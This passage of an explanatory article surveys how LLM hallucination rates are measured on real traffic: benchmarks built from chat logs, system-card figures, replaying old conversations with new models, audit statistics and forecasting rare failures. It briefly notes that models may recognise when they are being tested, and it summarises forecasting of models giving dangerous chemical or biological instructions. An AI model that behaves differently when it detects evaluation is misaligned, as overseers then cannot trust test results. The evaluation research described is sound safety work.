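Measuring the rate on real requests avoids both problems. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, did this with AuthenHallu, a set of 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with two questions and two responses. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses, or 31.4%.

That figure depends on a broad definition of hallucination. It includes 157 responses that conflict with known facts, 9 that conflict with the conversation and 85 that conflict with the user's request. In one of those 85, the user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. Such a response doesn't answer the question, but it may contain nothing unsupported. Without those 85 responses, the rate is 21%.

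The 400 conversations are also not a random sample of the original million. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and removed those with unsafe content, redacted names, or very short or very long questions. They then grouped the remaining 48,000 by topic and dropped the groups about stories and computer code, where errors are hard to judge, leaving about 25,600. They took conversations from each group in proportion to its size, but chose those closest to the group's centre, so unusual requests were unlikely to be selected.

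Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, with moderate agreement (κ = 0.59), and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. Both responses contained a hallucination in 88 conversations, compared with about 39 expected if the failures were independent. The 800 responses therefore carry less information than 800 independent ones would, and sampling error alone makes the rate uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

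The bigger limitation is the age of the models. The conversations date from April to August 2023, and 46% are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Only 5 of the 400 are with GPT-4. The 31.4% figure measures what those users received, but it is not an estimate for a current chatbot.

The rate also varied by topic, from 60% for mathematics and for dates to 14% for casual conversation and zero for jokes. A homework service and a companionship app using the same models would therefore have very different overall rates.

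### Real questions that researchers selected or rewrote

Other tests start from real conversations but change the mix of questions. For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. They trained a classifier to find questions likely to draw replies such as "I'm sorry, but", which gave them 8,067 candidates. They sorted these into five types, including complex reasoning and confused questions, and kept 100 of each type on which Alpaca, a weak early model, hallucinated.

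Alpaca's rate on the finished test, 99.2%, is therefore a result of how the questions were selected. GPT-4 Turbo's was 18.6%, ranging from 9% on requests involving images, sound or video to 33% on complex reasoning. Each type of request makes up a fifth of the test, however often people make such requests, so the average is not weighted to match ordinary use. The questions are also unusually hard. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not reflect everyday conversations.

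Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, extracted 7,919 names of people, places, products and other things that users had mentioned in WildChat. Instead of using the users' questions, they asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each one. An automatic system then checked every claim against web pages about the subject. More than half of the names had no Wikipedia page, and the models made more unsupported claims about those.

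About 7.7% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported. It made about 27 claims per answer, so an answer contained roughly two unsupported claims on average. The same output can therefore have a low hallucination rate per claim and a high rate per response. This is one reason Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of the input, output, evidence and unit of counting together.

Refusals complicate the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest share of unsupported claims, 6.6%, but it declined to describe 27% of the subjects, while GPT-4o declined fewer than 5%.

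The test also gives every name equal weight, so a celebrity whom thousands of users ask about counts as much as a local company that one user mentioned once. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues removed names that were ambiguous or had no usable web pages, which probably made the test easier.

### Factual errors in ChatGPT traffic

Developers can measure current models on current requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. It also reports results without web access on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The traffic figures in the table come from the card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

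| Model | Traffic, claims with an error | Traffic, responses with a major error | SimpleQA, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

All four models did far worse on SimpleQA, a hard test, than in traffic, but the ratio between the two error rates varies by model. The SimpleQA rate is nearly nine times the rate per claim in traffic for gpt-5-thinking and less than four times for o3. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, errors fell by 65% in traffic but by only 13% on SimpleQA. o3 and gpt-5-main were almost level on SimpleQA, although o3 made major errors in nearly twice as many responses to ordinary prompts.

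Difficulty is only part of the explanation. The models could search the web in only one of the tests, and a SimpleQA answer is a single fact, while a ChatGPT response contains several.

How often a model hallucinates also depends on how often it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare two smaller models on SimpleQA, where the older o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%. They got almost the same number right (24% and 22%), but the newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions and the older one 1%. Declining more often would probably reduce errors by less on ordinary prompts, where a model can more often produce or look up the correct answer.

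A language model with web access graded the claims in the traffic test. People who checked the claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. Even so, 25% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on each model's answers.

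Later figures show how much the measurement can change. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card gives GPT-5.2 Thinking an error rate of 0.8% per claim and 5.8% per response on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. It also gives new rates for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.1% and 7.3%. Compared with that model's original card, the rate per claim fell to a quarter, while the rate per response rose by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions, so the prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims probably changed, and only figures from the same card are safe to compare.

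### Tests on conversations that users flagged

OpenAI has also tested its newer models on conversations that users reported as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test and says that its error rates should be much higher than in production. The test checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

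Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether known errors persist, but they may exaggerate a newer model's improvement because they over-represent questions on which earlier models failed.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the published hallucination rates changed around Astra's launch. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained the changes by saying that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the setup and the run. Variation of that size is as large as Astra's 4.2% rate itself.

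Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. A difference between 4.2% and 2% could be chance if the test had a few hundred items, but not if it had several thousand. The figures probably come from the test on flagged conversations, the only test in the card's section on hallucinations. If so, Astra's rate in ordinary use should be below 4.2%, but the test doesn't show how far below.

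Some announcements give only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous model on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. The size of the improvement depends on the prompts, and readers can't convert either percentage into a rate without the baseline.

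Even strong models still have high error rates on hard benchmarks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of the questions in 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. The remaining 27% were wrong, which is about six times the error rate per claim that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking on ordinary prompts a year earlier. This difference does not show that Mythos Preview is less accurate in use.

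### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A model has no production logs until it is released, so they can't inform the decision to release it. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method instead takes recent conversations with the old model, removes its last response and has the new model write another. Each kind of request then appears about as often as in real use, and the new model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

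*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares simulation with other ways of estimating how often unwanted behaviours occur, using behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation came closer to the later production rate than a set of challenging prompts did in all four categories where the two could be compared. In 8 of 11 categories, it also came closer than assuming the old rate would continue. These results cover several kinds of misbehaviour, not just hallucination, but they are direct evidence that challenging prompts are a poor way to estimate frequency.

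Outside researchers can't use private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, whose conversations are public, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models write new responses to about 100,000 conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour with the rates in production. On average the predictions were off by a factor of about three, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. If the predicted rate is 0.1%, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1%.

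The result is less encouraging for hallucination. Sheahan and Carroll place "fabricated facts", one of the 19 categories, among the six most relevant to agents using tools. Prediction errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and two thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll used contain at most two user messages, so the data include little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to models.

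Even when the logs are recent, the earlier turns of each replayed conversation still contain the old model's answers. The simulation therefore won't show cases where the new model would have made a mistake in its first answer and built on it in its third.

### What logs leave open

Logs record users' questions and the system's answers, but not whether those answers are correct. Someone has to check each claim, and for questions about a user's own family, company or symptoms, there may be no source to check against. User complaints can't replace this checking, because people report only the errors they notice, and a fluent invention is easy to miss.

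Privacy rules also remove some conversations from the record. Ren and colleagues excluded every conversation with redacted names, although models often get questions about particular people wrong. In WildHallucinations, for most models, a smaller share of claims was supported when the subject was a person than when it was a place. Leaving out these questions could therefore make a system look more accurate than it is.

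The mix of requests also depends on the system. If a chatbot is bad at arithmetic, regular users learn to use a calculator instead, and arithmetic almost disappears from the logs. The measured rate then falls even though the chatbot has not improved. When a better version is released, people may start asking the difficult questions again, and the overall rate can rise even if the new version is more accurate on every topic. Suppose the old version hallucinates on 50% of arithmetic questions and 2% of others, and arithmetic makes up 1% of requests. The overall rate is about 2.5%. If the new version halves both rates but arithmetic grows to 10% of requests, the overall rate rises to 3.4%.

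Finally, a product may change while someone is measuring it. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a set of models with a router that chooses between them, and OpenAI keeps training the router on signals from users. Smaller models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. A hallucination rate measured for gpt-5-thinking is therefore not the rate for ChatGPT, which may itself change from one month to the next.

### Auditing a rare failure

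The simplest audit is to have people check a random sample of responses. If 10 out of 1,000 contain a hallucination, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

An audit that finds nothing still gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random responses contain no hallucination is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If n responses contain no hallucinations, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 responses. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. The limit assumes that the sample is random and that the checkers miss nothing. If they catch only half of all hallucinations, the limit doubles to 6/n.

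When hallucinations are rare, auditors can use a detector to find more of them, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose a detector flags 2% of a system's responses. The auditors check 500 flagged responses and find 200 hallucinations (40%), then check 500 unflagged ones and find 5 (1%). Pooling the results would give 20.5%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its share of all responses gives

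0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0178,

or about 1.8%. More than half of that comes from responses that the detector considered sound. An audit of flagged responses alone would miss this part, which is why an estimate like the one for the Korean financial service, which assumed no hallucinations among unflagged responses, may be too low.

The best way to divide the checks between flagged and unflagged responses depends on their purpose. An even split finds about 205 hallucinations to study, compared with about 18 in 1,000 random responses. But it estimates the rate no more precisely than the random sample (the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for both), because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 5 hallucinations found in the unflagged group. Checking about 90 flagged and 910 unflagged responses would reduce the standard error to about 0.34 points.

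Replacing the human checkers with a language model makes a much larger sample affordable, but its errors can swamp a low rate. For a judge with recall r and false-positive rate f that flags a share a of all responses, the true rate is

π = (a − f) / (r − f).

On AuthenHallu, Gemma 3 27B caught 72% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 28% of the sound responses. It therefore flagged 42% of all responses, when the annotated rate was 31.4%. Mistral 7B flagged only 14%. Qwen3-32B flagged 32%, almost exactly the annotated rate. More than a third of its flags were wrong, but it missed about the same number of hallucinations, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

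The formula can correct such biases if r and f are well known, but this is difficult when hallucinations are rare. With Gemma's error rates, a system that never hallucinated would have 28.2% of its responses flagged, and one that hallucinated 1% of the time would have 28.7%. A small error in the estimate of f would hide this difference.

### Forecasting from a small test to large-scale use

A popular service may handle billions of requests, so a failure too rare to appear in any test of practical size can still happen every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a few hundred or thousand test queries.

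The method estimates each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query produced a failure. One can estimate p by sampling many outputs, or calculate it from the model's own probabilities if the behaviour is a particular text. Some queries have a higher p than others even when no output in the test fails, and the forecast uses the highest.

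The method converts each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assumes that among high-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of queries in the deployment.

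−log p for the riskiest query therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. −log p has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Continuing the pattern gives about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, 13% for 100,000 and 26% for a million. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failures.

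The riskiest query is not the only concern. If queries 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is 63%, even though no query is dangerous by itself.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a system look safer than it is.

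They did not test hallucination, and applying the method to it would be harder. An output that explains how to make chlorine gas will usually name certain ingredients, so a program can search for a keyword, but an invented fact can take any form, so each sampled output would need a fact-check. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, it can't distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01% from one with a probability of zero.

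An audit of a random sample can estimate the overall hallucination rate without extrapolation, because that rate doesn't grow with the number of requests. Forecasting is useful instead for a specific, serious failure, such as an invented drug dose, where the developer needs to know whether it will happen at all.

The main assumption is that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. A stress test deliberately breaks this assumption, so extrapolating from its results would predict the riskiest query in a much larger stress test. Even queries from past use may stop being representative as people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the highest probability seen so far as a warning signal and refitting the line with new queries.
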